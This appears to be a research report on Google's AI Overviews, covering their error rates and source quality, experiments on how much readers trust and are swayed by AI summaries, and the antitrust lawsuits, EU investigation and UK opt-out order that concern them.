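| First three | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| First five | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| First ten | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Whole page | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Overviews therefore cite slightly less credible sites than the first few results, but more credible sites than the page as a whole. The top rows are the fairer comparison for users, because people click mostly on the first few links.

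Two other studies found that overviews cite slightly weaker sources than ordinary results on some measures. When Grossman and colleagues searched for members of the US Congress and recent runners-up, 11.4 percent of the sources with credibility ratings in overviews were rated questionable, compared with 10.6 percent in ordinary results. In the health test, overviews cited slightly weaker pages than the top five results on four of six criteria, such as whether a page disclosed its funding. They relied more on commercial sites such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on hospitals and government health services.

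All these comparisons leave out many sites. Aral and colleagues could find a rating for only about a fifth of the links in their data. Xu and colleagues could score 60 percent of the sources in overviews and 49 percent of the other links.

Small differences in the credibility of sources may not affect the answers much. In the Oumi test, overviews cited Facebook in 5 percent of correct answers and 7 percent of wrong ones. Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the sources was largely unrelated to the share of claims they supported. Overviews can also misread good sources. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organization's list of members, which includes him, but said there was no record of his induction.

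The sources also change from one search to the next. Grossman and colleagues ran each of 100 queries twice at the same moment. On average, the two overviews shared 66 percent of their combined sources, compared with 78 percent for ordinary results. The wording of an answer tends to change with its sources, so two people can ask the same question and only one get a right answer. An accuracy rate of 91 percent is therefore an average over repeated searches as well as questions.

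### Tens of millions of errors an hour

The Times reported that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. TechSpot put the number of errors at more than 57 million an hour. That is a tenth of all searches, so it assumes that every search shows an overview. Chandler (2026), writing for TechRepublic, put the number at up to 225 billion a year, or about 26 million an hour, which implies that half of all searches show an overview.

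With the US trigger rate of 43 percent and the error rate from February 2026, the estimate is

*570 million × 0.43 × 0.09 = 22 million wrong answers an hour*

The phrase "tens of millions" therefore survives, but only if people around the world see overviews as often as Americans do and ask questions as difficult as those in SimpleQA. The error rate on everyday searches is unknown, and the total depends heavily on it:

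| Error rate on everyday searches | Wrong answers an hour | Wrong answers per user each month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 million | 1 |
| 3% | 7 million | 3 |
| 9% | 22 million | 8 |

The last column divides the errors equally among 2 billion users, each of whom would see nearly 90 overviews a month. It shows the risk to one person better than the hourly total does. Many of the mistakes would be trivial, and people would never read some of them.

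Wrong answers are hard for users to spot by their tone. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for children, ran more than 2,600 searches on child accounts and published the results in July 2026. It found that overviews and AI Mode gave right and wrong answers with similar confidence, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). They also treated forum posts as comparable to medical institutions. Google disputes the report, according to Bonggolto's *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (2026).

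### The missing comparison with ordinary results

These error rates don't show whether overviews leave people worse informed. The Decoder points out that the Oumi test didn't examine whether users would have found better answers in ordinary search results. Web pages contain mistakes too, and people can misread a correct page or give up before they find one.

The estimate of 22 million errors an hour doesn't show whether overviews leave users with more wrong answers or fewer, because that depends on how often they would have been wrong using ordinary results. Suppose overviews are wrong 9 percent of the time and users believe them. If the same users would have been wrong 5 percent of the time with ordinary results, overviews add about 10 million wrong answers an hour. If they would have been wrong 15 percent of the time, overviews prevent about 15 million.

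The health test could have provided part of this comparison, but Agnoli and colleagues applied the physicians' criteria only to the overviews. They compared the credibility of the top five results but did not grade the information in them. A patient who opened only the first result might have found a more complete answer than the overview gave, or one that missed just as many of the physicians' points.

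The closest evidence comes from two randomized experiments by Spatharioti and colleagues (2025), which Aral and colleagues cite. People who used a search tool based on a language model finished their tasks in half the time of people who used ordinary search. They were about as accurate when the tool was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. If overviews work the same way, they make people less accurate only on searches where the overview is wrong. On questions like those in SimpleQA, overviews would cause at most nine extra wrong answers per hundred searches, and fewer if some people would have got the answer wrong anyway.

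## How far readers trust and are influenced by the summaries

A wrong overview does little damage if readers doubt it or check it, so the harm to users depends on reliance as well as error rates. Chapekis and colleagues found that members of Pew's panel rarely opened the cited pages. But people who don't click may also not believe what they read, so measuring trust requires experiments. The largest experiment used real answers from Google. Most of the others used imitation summaries or chatbots, so they are less direct evidence about AI Overviews.

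### What makes readers trust an answer

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested how presentation affects trust in AI answers. In March and April 2024, they showed 4,927 US adults Google's answers to nine queries, such as "how often do adults need vaccines" and whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime. They had collected the answers that January, when Google was still testing AI answers with volunteers.

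Li and Aral randomly divided the participants into six groups. Everyone read the same text, but one group saw it as a plain AI answer and the other groups each saw it with one change. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and Li and Aral averaged the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

| Change to the plain AI answer | Trust | Willingness to share it |
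|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Colored highlighting of uncertain statements | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Explanation of how Google's AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Share of users who found it helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Presented as an ordinary search result, not as AI | +0.04 | +0.14 |

These effects are small. The standard deviation of trust scores was about 1.2 points, and adding links raised trust by less than a tenth of that. Li and Aral also report that people trust AI answers less than ordinary search results, but the difference was only 0.04 points and, according to one of their checks, could be due to chance. People were more clearly reluctant to share an answer when they knew AI had written it.

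When Li and Aral replaced one of the links in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one, trust barely changed (−0.02). Aral and colleagues cite this as evidence that links increase trust even when they are wrong. Hardly anyone probably opened the bad link, since adding links led to only about one extra click for every three answers. Readers seem to treat links as a sign of quality, but the experiment doesn't show that they would trust a bad source after seeing it.

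One of the real answers contained an error that the researchers had not introduced. Google was asked about government policy to fight inflation and suggested more government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, citing an article about deflation. Adding links increased trust in this answer too.

Links had a larger effect on trust among people without a college degree and people who had not worked in technology. Aral and colleagues conclude that these groups are more vulnerable to errors in AI search. However, graduates and technology workers trusted AI answers more to begin with, so it isn't clear which groups would believe more false answers.

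Li and Aral also found that participants who trusted an answer more spent less time on it, which they suggest is because trust makes people less careful. The difference was small. Each extra point of trust was associated with about one second less on a page that took most people nearly a minute.

### Whether a summary can change opinions

A summary can influence readers through what it emphasizes, even if everything in it is true. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,004 US adults with mock search pages about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed 12 results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words, labeled as an AI Overview. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written it from the same results,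 with instructions to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms.

Participants then answered questions on six-point scales. Compared with people who saw no summary, they moved toward the summary's position by these amounts:

| | Benefits summary | Harms summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intention to use it | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Views on policy | 0.06 | 0.34 |

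The shifts in attitude are about a quarter of a standard deviation. If we picked one person who had seen a summary and one who hadn't, the first would be closer to the summary's position about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the summaries had no effect. The summaries about benefits had no clear effect on intentions or policy views. This could mean that warnings persuade people more, but the differences between the two kinds of summary could also be due to chance.

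Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than summaries in the middle, by 0.15 points when they described benefits and 0.26 when they described harms. Together with the averages in the table, this implies that a harms summary moved attitudes by about 0.53 points at the top and 0.27 in the middle. Placement had no clear effect on intentions or policy views. Moving overviews down the page might therefore weaken their influence, but it wouldn't remove it.

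Whether this influence is harmful depends on the summary's content. For example, a summary about raw milk may protect readers if it emphasizes the risks, but may lead them to drink it and become ill if it emphasizes only the benefits.

The experiment probably differs from real searching. Xu, Dash and colleagues made the summaries one-sided on purpose, and participants couldn't click on the results or choose their own queries. They answered the questions right after reading, so the effect may have faded within days.

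Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the topic and on people who trusted AI more. If real overviews also have more influence on people who know less, they may more often reach the people they influence more. Overviews appear mostly for searches phrased as questions, and Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery suspect that people who type full questions tend to know less about the subject.

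AI search may also narrow what people look for. Aral and colleagues cite experiments by Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) in which people using a language model asked for and read a narrower range of views than people using ordinary search. A model that expressed opinions tended to reinforce what its users already thought.

### Speed and accuracy

The best evidence that AI answers save time comes from an early version of the experiments on search tools in the previous section. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. About half the participants used an ordinary list of links from Bing, and the rest used an imitation AI search tool built on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model.

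| | Ordinary links | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Searches per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on four routine choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on a choice where the tool often erred | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

The time saved on routine choices is a large benefit, but it may not extend to most AI Overviews. Comparing two cars takes several steps, while many overviews answer a question that readers could resolve almost as quickly by opening the first link. Agarwal and Sen found no change in satisfaction when they hid real overviews.

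For the last choice, Spatharioti and colleagues picked a car whose cargo space the AI tool tended to report with the rear seats up instead of down. The tool gave different answers to differently worded queries, so many people never saw the mistake. Of the 51 people using it, 27 got the wrong figure and chose the wrong car, while the other 24 got the correct figure and chose correctly. The accuracy of 47 percent therefore makes people look more skeptical than they were. Nobody who saw the wrong figure searched for it again, although it was suspiciously small. People using the AI tool rated its results as no less reliable than people using ordinary links rated theirs.

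Readers have a better chance of noticing such a mistake in an overview, because it cites sources and appears above ordinary results. The participants also earned a flat fee and weren't spending their own money on a car. The near-total reliance in this experiment is therefore best treated as an upper limit on how much readers rely on overviews.

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people who used an AI assistant to answer questions about videos. A helpful assistant made them substantially more accurate, mainly on long videos. When the researchers had the assistant give wrong answers, people typically accepted them and their accuracy fell considerably.

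In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Frommholz, 2026), 30 people used a social science search engine with and without AI summaries. They tended to report less effort and more confidence in their decisions with the summaries, but the differences could be due to chance in such a small group.

### What people learn

Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared learning from a language model's summaries with learning from ordinary web searches. Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reproduces their abstract, which covers seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People who learned from summaries developed shallower knowledge, even when the core facts were the same. They argue that a summary spares people the work of finding and combining sources, and that this work is part of how people learn.

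Part of the evidence for shallower knowledge is self-reported, but part comes from 1,501 evaluators who rated advice that participants wrote based on what they had learned. The evaluators didn't know where the advice came from. According to infoDOCKET (2025), they found advice from participants who had used a language model less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

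However, the participants had little reason to try hard. PsyPost points out that their pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. Someone learning about their own illness might read a summary and then go on to read other sources.

Other studies found that summaries help people learn. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of research on visual attention, describes an experiment in which AI-generated summaries of a video improved scores on a test taken straight afterwards. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, cite a study by Yang and colleagues in which people with a chatbot alongside ordinary search learned more in the short term, although they opened fewer search results.

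These findings may differ because the summary accompanied the material in the video experiment and the chatbot accompanied a search engine in Yang's study, while the summary replaced searching in Melumad and Yun's experiments. If so, an overview helps people who go on to read a page and hurts the learning of people who would have read one but stop at the summary.

*More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which people doing research reported less mental effort with ChatGPT than with a search engine, but the search engine users seemed to engage with the subject in more depth. Whether less effort helps or harms readers depends on why they are searching. Shallow knowledge is often enough, as when someone looks up a shop's opening hours, and they can spend the saved effort on something else.

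### Getting readers to check

Aral and colleagues recommend a "two-click rule", under which people open at least two primary sources behind an AI answer before making a decision about health, money, law or civic matters. Teaching people to do this may be difficult.

Bink and colleagues gave 261 people a health question, such as whether traction helps lower back pain. Some saw an imitation AI overview with a wrong answer, which the researchers had instructed Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write. Others saw the same kind of overview next to a chatbot that coached them in evaluating sources without giving them the answer. People engaged with the coach, but it didn't significantly increase the share of correct answers or how much people searched. Time spent talking to it left less time for looking at search results.

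Warnings attached to specific statements have worked better. In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues used color to mark figures in which the model had low confidence. On the choice where the tool tended to err, participants' accuracy was 26 percent without highlighting, 53 percent with only low-confidence figures marked in red, and 58 percent with high-confidence figures also marked in green. People who saw the warnings were more likely to search again.

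Highlighting also lowered trust in Li and Aral's experiment, where orange marked statements that conflicted with other evidence online. Most of the fall probably came from answers that showed only orange, because trust in them was 0.34 points lower than in answers that also had supported statements in green. Lower trust is useful if the marked statements are wrong, but if the statements are right, it could make readers reject good answers. Spatharioti and colleagues arranged their test so that mistakes would usually be marked as low confidence. A real system can assign high confidence to its mistakes, which would then appear in green.

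### From errors to wrong beliefs

A simple model can combine the error rate with reliance. Suppose that a reader relies on an overview if they believe it and don't check it:

*reliance = trust rate × (1 − checking rate)*

Everyone else uses the ordinary results and is wrong as often as people are without an overview. Then

*share of readers left with a wrong belief = reliance × overview error rate + (1 − reliance) × ordinary error rate*

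We assume that 5 percent of overviews are wrong, 80 percent of readers believe what they read, and 10 percent of those who do check it. The error rate is between the 9 percent measured on hard trivia and the lower rate that seems likely for easier questions. The trust rate is a guess, lower than the near-total reliance on the imitation search tool. The checking rate is close to the 9 percent of visits in which Pew's panel clicked either a cited link or an ordinary result.

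The final assumption is that people using only ordinary results end up wrong 4 percent of the time. This is lower than the error rate for users of ordinary links, who chose the wrong car on about 8 percent of routine choices, because most everyday questions are probably easier than that.

Out of 1,000 searches with an overview, 50 overviews are wrong. Readers believe 40 of these, but 4 of those readers check the answer, which leaves 36 with a wrong belief. Across all 1,000 searches, 280 readers doubt or check the overview, and 11 of them get a wrong answer from the ordinary results. That makes 47 wrong beliefs, compared with 40 if there were no overviews, so overviews add about 7.

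The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Range | Wrong beliefs added per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview error rate | 5% | 1% to 9% | −22 to +36 |
| Ordinary error rate | 4% | 1% to 8% | +29 to −22 |
| Trust rate | 80% | 60% to 100% | +5 to +9 |
| Checking rate | 10% | 1% to 30% | +8 to +6 |

The most important unknown is the difference between the error rate of overviews and that of people who read ordinary pages. This difference determines whether overviews leave people better or worse informed, while trust and checking determine only how large the effect is. Questions that overviews get wrong are probably also harder to answer from ordinary pages, so measuring the two rates on different sets of questions would reveal little about the difference.

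Reliance matters much more when an overview is wrong and the ordinary results are usually right. Suppose an overview gives everyone a scammer's phone number, and only 4 percent would otherwise have found a wrong one. Under the same assumptions, it would add 691 wrong beliefs per 1,000 searches. Raising the checking rate from 10 to 50 percent would cut that to 384. On average searches, the same change would prevent only about three wrong beliefs per 1,000.

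The model also assumes that readers are equally likely to believe right and wrong answers. If they doubt wrong answers more often, the model underestimates how well overviews do. The experiment with the car that had too little cargo space gives little reason to expect such doubt, but absurd answers, such as advice to eat rocks, are easier to spot.

A full comparison would also count the time saved. If relying on an overview saves ten seconds, the 720 people who rely on one together save two hours and form about seven extra wrong beliefs, or one for every 17 minutes saved. For that saving, seven errors could be acceptable if the questions are about actors' ages and far too many if they are about drug doses.

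## The Penske and Chegg lawsuits and the European Commission's investigation

Some publishers have taken their complaints about AI Overviews to courts and competition authorities. They argue that Google used its power over search to get their content on terms they would otherwise have refused. In September 2026 a US judge dismissed lawsuits by Chegg, an online education company, and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, has been investigating a similar complaint since December 2025.

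### The competition argument

Liu breaks the case against Google into four claims:

1. Websites can't do without Google Search.
2. Google listed a site in Search only if it could also use the site's content in AI Overviews.
3. This condition kept sites in the overviews that would otherwise have left.
4. As a result, Google paid publishers less, or rival AI services were at a disadvantage.

A US court has accepted the core of the first claim. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally monopolized general search, with a market share above 80 percent since at least 2009, as Singh and Scott Morton (2025) recount in *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google*. Google has appealed, and the appeals court could still overturn the ruling. As of 21 October 2026, when the U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United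 States* (2026), the court had not scheduled oral argument.

There is also good evidence that Google imposed the condition. Until 2026, a site could stay out of overviews only by blocking Google's search crawler or removing the text extracts from its search listings, and both reduced its traffic. Liu mentions a 2019 Google experiment in which a display similar to a listing without an extract cut traffic to news publishers by 45 percent. Google offered a separate control over AI training, Google-Extended, that had no effect on search. But according to Singh and Scott Morton, trial testimony showed that Google applied it only to products of its AI lab, Google DeepMind, and treated overviews as part of search. Internal documents showed that Google had considered giving publishers more control but decided to "silently update" its policy instead.

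It is much less clear that many sites would have left. Singh and Scott Morton write that half of publishers opted out of AI training when they could. But their evidence is that honoring the opt-outs would have removed 80 billion of the 160 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in Google's training data. Half the text may come from far fewer than half the publishers, because large sites supply more of it. A publisher might also refuse to let Google train on its articles, because training brings few or no visits, but accept a summary that links to them.

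The effect on payment is hard to measure because outsiders rarely see the terms of licensing deals. OpenAI, Amazon and Meta have licensed content from some publishers, so the content has a market value. Google has signed fewer deals, although Abu-Fadel reports that about 400 publishers now take part in its AI licensing pilot for news. Google is also reportedly testing payments for content used in overviews and AI Mode. Liu argues that rival AI services must pay for content that Google gets free, because they can't offer publishers comparable search traffic in exchange.

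### Tying and buyer power

A company ties two products when it won't supply one that customers need unless they also take the other. For example, a manufacturer might refuse to sell a printer to anyone who doesn't also buy its ink. Singh and Scott Morton argue that Google does something similar as a buyer, because it won't take a site's content for search listings unless it can also use that content to write AI answers.

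A buyer that suppliers can't avoid has monopsony power. It can pay them less than it would if it had to compete with other buyers, as when American sugar refiners held down the price of sugar beets. Websites receive visits from Google instead of money, so Singh and Scott Morton see AI Overviews as a cut in the price Google pays for content. Google uses the content for more purposes and sends fewer visits in return.

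They argue that Google is the dominant buyer of content for search because it is the dominant supplier of search. This is plausible, but Mehta's 2024 ruling was about the services that Google supplies to users. Anyone who sued Google over its power as a buyer would have to persuade a court that its dominance as a supplier also makes it the dominant buyer.

A simple example shows how the condition could reduce what a site earns. The lowest fee a site would accept for supplying its content to overviews is

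*lowest acceptable fee = income lost by supplying the content − value of being cited*

Suppose a site earns $100,000 a year from search visits. Supplying its content to AI overviews costs it $8,000 a year, and the citations it gets in return are worth $3,000. If the site could refuse without losing those visits, it would ask for at least $5,000 a year to supply the content. But if refusing means losing the $100,000, it will supply the content for free, so that condition costs it $5,000 a year.

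If Google could write nearly the same overviews from competitors' pages, the site would lose most of those visits whether or not it supplied its own content, so supplying it might cost the site only $2,000. Since the citations are worth $3,000, the site would take part for free even if it could leave without a penalty. The overviews would still hurt the site, but the condition would not change its decision to take part.

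Liu's evidence suggests that many sites are in the second position, since almost none left in the weeks after Google removed the search penalty in 2026. Their content may still be valuable to Google collectively, because if every site on a subject refused together, Google would struggle to write good overviews about it and might have to pay. Singh and Scott Morton note that publishers are dispersed and have no collective bargaining power.

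### Google's defense

Google asked the US court to dismiss Penske's lawsuit in January 2026. It described overviews as a lawful improvement to its product and accused Penske of using antitrust law to protect an older business model from AI, according to The Fashion Law's *Google Says AI Overviews Aren't Anticompetitive in Bid to Dismiss PMC Suit* (2026). It also argued that a publisher's loss of clicks is not harm to competition. Law360's *PENSKE MEDIA CORPORATION et al v. GOOGLE LLC et al* reports that Google called its conduct a lawful "refusal to deal" on Penske's preferred terms. Google's position is that it lists sites for free, and sites that benefit from this have no right to dictate the conditions.

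A Google spokesperson also told Columbia Journalism Review that overviews make search more helpful. Singh and Scott Morton cite a survey in which about 71 percent of people said Google Search was the same or better since overviews were introduced, and 37 percent said they would turn them off if they could. The 71 percent includes people who noticed no improvement, and Agarwal and Sen's experiment found no measurable gain in satisfaction.

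It is unclear how much weight a US court would give to benefits to users. Singh and Scott Morton argue that harm to suppliers is enough when a company abuses its power as a buyer. In a 2002 case about payphones, an appeals court ruled that the plaintiffs didn't have to prove harm to callers if the phone company had harmed the owners of the places where payphones stood. But in a 2018 case about American Express, the Supreme Court considered merchants and cardholders together. A court that treated search in the same way could weigh users' gains against publishers' losses.

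Another possible defense is efficiency. Liu points out that Google uses one index for ordinary results and overviews, and that setting a single condition for all sites spares it from negotiating with millions of them. This could justify using content by default, but it is a weaker reason for not letting sites opt out. Google has since built a setting that removes a site from overviews, and it says that using the setting does not affect the site's search ranking.

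### What Chegg and Penske alleged

Chegg sued in February 2025. According to *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026), it complained that overviews were reducing its traffic and affiliate revenue. Students can also take their questions to chatbots, so at a trial Chegg would have had to separate the effect of overviews from that of services such as ChatGPT.

Penske sued Google in September 2025, becoming the first major US publisher to do so over the summaries. Its content attracts 120 million online visitors a month, according to Claims Journal's *Rolling Stone, Billboard Owner Penske Sues Google Over AI Overviews* (2025). Penske said Google would have to pay publishers to republish their work if it didn't have such power over search. It also reported significant declines in clicks from Google since the summaries were rolled out. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Penske blamed the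 summaries for lower advertising and affiliate revenue, and accused Google of unjustly enriching itself with other people's journalism.

Penske and Chegg both accused Google of reciprocal dealing, in which one business agrees to buy from another only if the other buys from it. They alleged that Google provided search traffic in return for content it could use for AI. They also described this arrangement as a tie between traffic and content, and Penske alleged a second tie between Google Search and AI Overviews. According to PPC Land, Penske's lawyers argued in a February 2026 filing that the open web depended on a long-standing exchange of content for visits, and that Google had broken that exchange.

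### Why the judge dismissed the cases

Judge Mehta, who had ruled against Google in 2024, dismissed both cases on 30 September 2026. He wrote that the companies' claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Reuters, quoted in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*).

*The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI* (Singh, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the judge's reasons. Singh criticizes Google's conduct and wants the government to sue on a different theory. By her account, the reciprocal dealing claims failed because the companies had not plausibly alleged a bargain. Publishers let Google use their pages and expected visits in return, but Google never agreed to send any. A listed page might get many visits or none, depending on its rank and on what people searched for.

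The alleged tie between traffic and content failed for a similar reason. Google couldn't have made traffic conditional on content if it had never promised any particular amount of traffic. Penske's other alleged tie failed because a tie requires two separate products, and Mehta regarded search and its AI features as a single product.

According to *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (久遠, 2026), a report on the Japanese website Media Innovation, Mehta also found that the companies had defined the market too vaguely to support a claim of attempted monopolization. He did not examine their claims under state law.

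In March, Mehta had dismissed a similar case by two newspaper publishers, Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers, which argued that Google tied search traffic to the supply of their content. He reasoned that Google was acquiring the content, so this was an exchange and not a sale of two products together. "Coercive or not, this is simply not a tying arrangement" as courts have understood it, he wrote, according to Press Gazette.

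None of these rulings shows that overviews are harmless. When a defendant asks for dismissal, the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. Mehta acknowledged harm to publishers, according to *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims* (Montti, 2026). But he hadn't heard evidence about the size or cause of the losses.

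Liu reports that Chegg and Penske have both appealed. If they win their appeals, they will probably still have to prove their allegations in the trial court. Their best argument may be that Google set a clear condition for being listed, even though it promised no traffic. But they would have to explain why imposing that condition counts as reciprocal dealing or tying.

Singh thinks a claim based on Google's power as a buyer would avoid many of these problems. Plaintiffs would argue that indexing and AI are two uses of content that Google insists on acquiring together. They would not have to prove a promise of traffic, or that search and overviews are separate products to users. Publishers already license content to AI companies separately, which supports treating the uses as distinct.

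But courts usually define a tie as a seller forcing a second product on a buyer, so they would have to extend the definition to a buyer's demands to accept the claim. A judge might also decide that summarizing a page is just a newer way of using it for search. Singh argues that government agencies are better equipped than publishers to bring such a novel case.

### The European Commission's case

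The European Commission opened case AT.40983 on 9 December 2025. It is examining whether Google imposed unfair terms on publishers and creators, and whether Google put rival AI developers at a disadvantage by giving itself privileged access to content, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025). The case covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and Google's use of YouTube videos for AI.

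The Commission is concerned that Google used publishers' content without appropriate compensation and that publishers couldn't refuse "without losing access to Google Search" (quoted by Davies and Cohen). The Independent Publishers Alliance, which has 45 members, had made much the same complaint to the Commission on 30 June 2025. Creatives Unite's *Commission to investigate Google's AI practices* reports that the European Publishers Council welcomed the investigation and wants publishers to agree on payment and have a right to refuse.

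Opening a case doesn't imply that the Commission will find a violation. The Commission has no legal deadline for a decision, according to European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use*. In November 2026, almost a year after the case opened, Liu still described it as an investigation.

EU law gives publishers an argument that US law mostly doesn't. A US monopolist generally breaks the law only if it excludes competitors by improper means, while a dominant company in the EU can also break the law by exploiting its customers or suppliers. Singh and Scott Morton describe two ways Google might have done so.

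One possible abuse is an unfair price. The EU's test for sellers is whether a price is excessive and also unfair, either in itself or compared with competing products. For a buyer like Google, the equivalent would be paying far less than the content is worth. The Commission could compare Google's terms with the fees other AI companies pay, but those deals may be a poor guide because they mostly involve well-known publishers, and AI companies without a search engine can't offer as many visits in return.

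The Commission could also find that Google imposed an unfair condition. It would have to show that Google's terms harmed publishers and were unnecessary for, or disproportionate to, any legitimate aim. The new opt-out setting could count against Google because it suggests that a less restrictive arrangement was possible all along. The setting lets publishers refuse from now on, but it doesn't settle whether Google should have let them refuse in 2024 or paid for the content.

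Competition authorities reached conflicting decisions in earlier disputes over snippets. After Germany gave publishers rights over snippets in 2013, Google said it would remove them from publishers' search listings unless the publishers licensed them for free. Axel Springer refused and reported a 40 percent loss of traffic. Germany's competition authority found no abuse, partly because snippets brought publishers visits. When Google made a similar demand in France, the French authority decided in 2020 that the demand was probably unfair and ordered Google to negotiate in good faith. Google later committed to sharing data on how often people saw and clicked publishers' content.

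The German reasoning would help Google less in a case about AI overviews, because the experiments found that overviews reduce visits. ICLE's *Groundhog Day for Publishers* also concludes that publishers have better evidence of lost clicks now than in the earlier disputes.

### Why lost clicks are not enough

The same fall in visits would play a different role in each case:

| | US monopolization law | EU law on dominant companies |
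|---|---|---|
| Google's power | Monopoly or buyer power in a defined market | A dominant position in a defined market |
| Google's conduct | Excludes competition | Excludes competition or exploits trading partners |
| Lost visits | May show injury, but publishers have no right to traffic | May help to show that the terms were unfair |
| Low payment | Generally lawful by itself | Can be unlawful if it is unfair |
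| Possible defense | Benefits to competition that milder conduct couldn't achieve | A legitimate aim, pursued by proportionate means |

US plaintiffs usually have to prove harm to competition before the defendant has to justify its conduct, and most fail. Singh and Scott Morton cite a study of cases from 1999 to 2009, which found that courts dismissed 97 percent of them at that stage.

Losing business to a competitor is not, by itself, harm to competition. If Google shows the date of the next full moon, a website about the moon may lose most of its visitors because people can get the same fact faster. To make a competition case, the website would need to show more than that loss, such as that Google obtained the information by abusing its power over search. Agarwal and Sen acknowledge that their experiment doesn't establish an antitrust violation.

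Another limitation of their experiment is that it measures only how overviews affect clicks. A case about the tie requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if sites could have refused without losing their place in search.

| What Google would have done without the condition | Harm caused by the condition |
|---|---|
| Shown the same overviews, with unpaid content | None |
| Shown the same overviews, but paid for content | Missing fees |
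| Shown fewer overviews because many sites refused | Lost visits, and any missing fees |

Overviews could therefore cause a large loss of clicks in all three situations, but the condition caused a loss only in the last. In the second situation, publishers' damages would depend on what Google would have paid, which click data can't show.

Licensing contracts and Google's internal estimates of what publishers' content is worth would be better evidence. The Commission can require Google to hand over these records during its investigation. Private plaintiffs in the United States usually have to get past a motion to dismiss before they can obtain them, which Chegg and Penske have so far failed to do.

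## The UK order that let websites opt out

The complaints against Google rest on the assumption that many websites would have kept their content out of AI Overviews if they could have done so without losing search traffic. This can now be checked, because an order from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) led Google to add a setting that lets a site opt out of its AI answers without, Google says, losing its place in ordinary search. Google made the setting available worldwide on 31 August 2026, and almost no sites opted out in the first eleven weeks. But publishers may still object to overviews, because a site that opts out on its own doesn't regain the visits it lost.

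### Four ways to refuse

Liu compares the four controls that websites have had:

| Control | Available | Keeps a site out of overviews? | Cost in ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Google's search crawler or forbid indexing | Always | Yes | Pages disappear, or appear without a description |
| Remove snippets | Always | Yes | Listings lose their text extract, and so some clicks |
| Block Google-Extended | Since September 2023 | No | None |
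| New opt-out control | Since 31 August 2026 (17 June for some UK sites) | Yes | None, according to Google |

The first two controls work, but hardly any websites were willing to lose traffic by using them. Only 0.2 percent of the search listings in Liu's data had no snippet.

Google-Extended lets sites opt out of AI training but not overviews. Before the new setting became available, sites that blocked Google-Extended were cited in overviews on 40 percent of the results pages where they ranked in the top ten, compared with 47 percent for sites that blocked no AI crawlers.

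The new control, a setting in Search Console, covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover together, so a site can't leave one and stay in the others. An owner can apply it to a whole domain, a subdomain or a directory, such as a newspaper's recipe section, but not yet to a single page. Google says opting out takes effect within one or two days and is not a ranking signal. A site that opts out still loses any clicks its links in AI answers would have brought.

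### What the CMA ordered

UK law lets the CMA set rules for a company with "strategic market status", which means substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity. The CMA gave Google that status in general search in October 2025. The designation doesn't imply that Google broke competition law, so the CMA didn't have to prove the kind of violation that Chegg and Penske alleged in the United States.

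The CMA explained its reasons for the order in *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), published on 3 June. It found that publishers had too little choice over how Google's AI used their content, too little information about that use, and no assurance that Google would credit them properly. It expected better controls to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations with Google. It also expected users to benefit, because publishers with more secure income can produce more and better content.

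The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to let publishers withhold their content from both the training of its AI models and the grounding of their answers. Google may not rank a site lower in ordinary search results for opting out, or get the withheld content from another source. It must also give publishers figures on how users engage with their content in AI answers, and take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately.

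Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply with most of the order and has until March 2027 to offer control over individual pages. The order lasts until October 2030. It protects publishers based in any country, but only in answers shown to people in the UK. Google made the setting available worldwide, which the order did not require.

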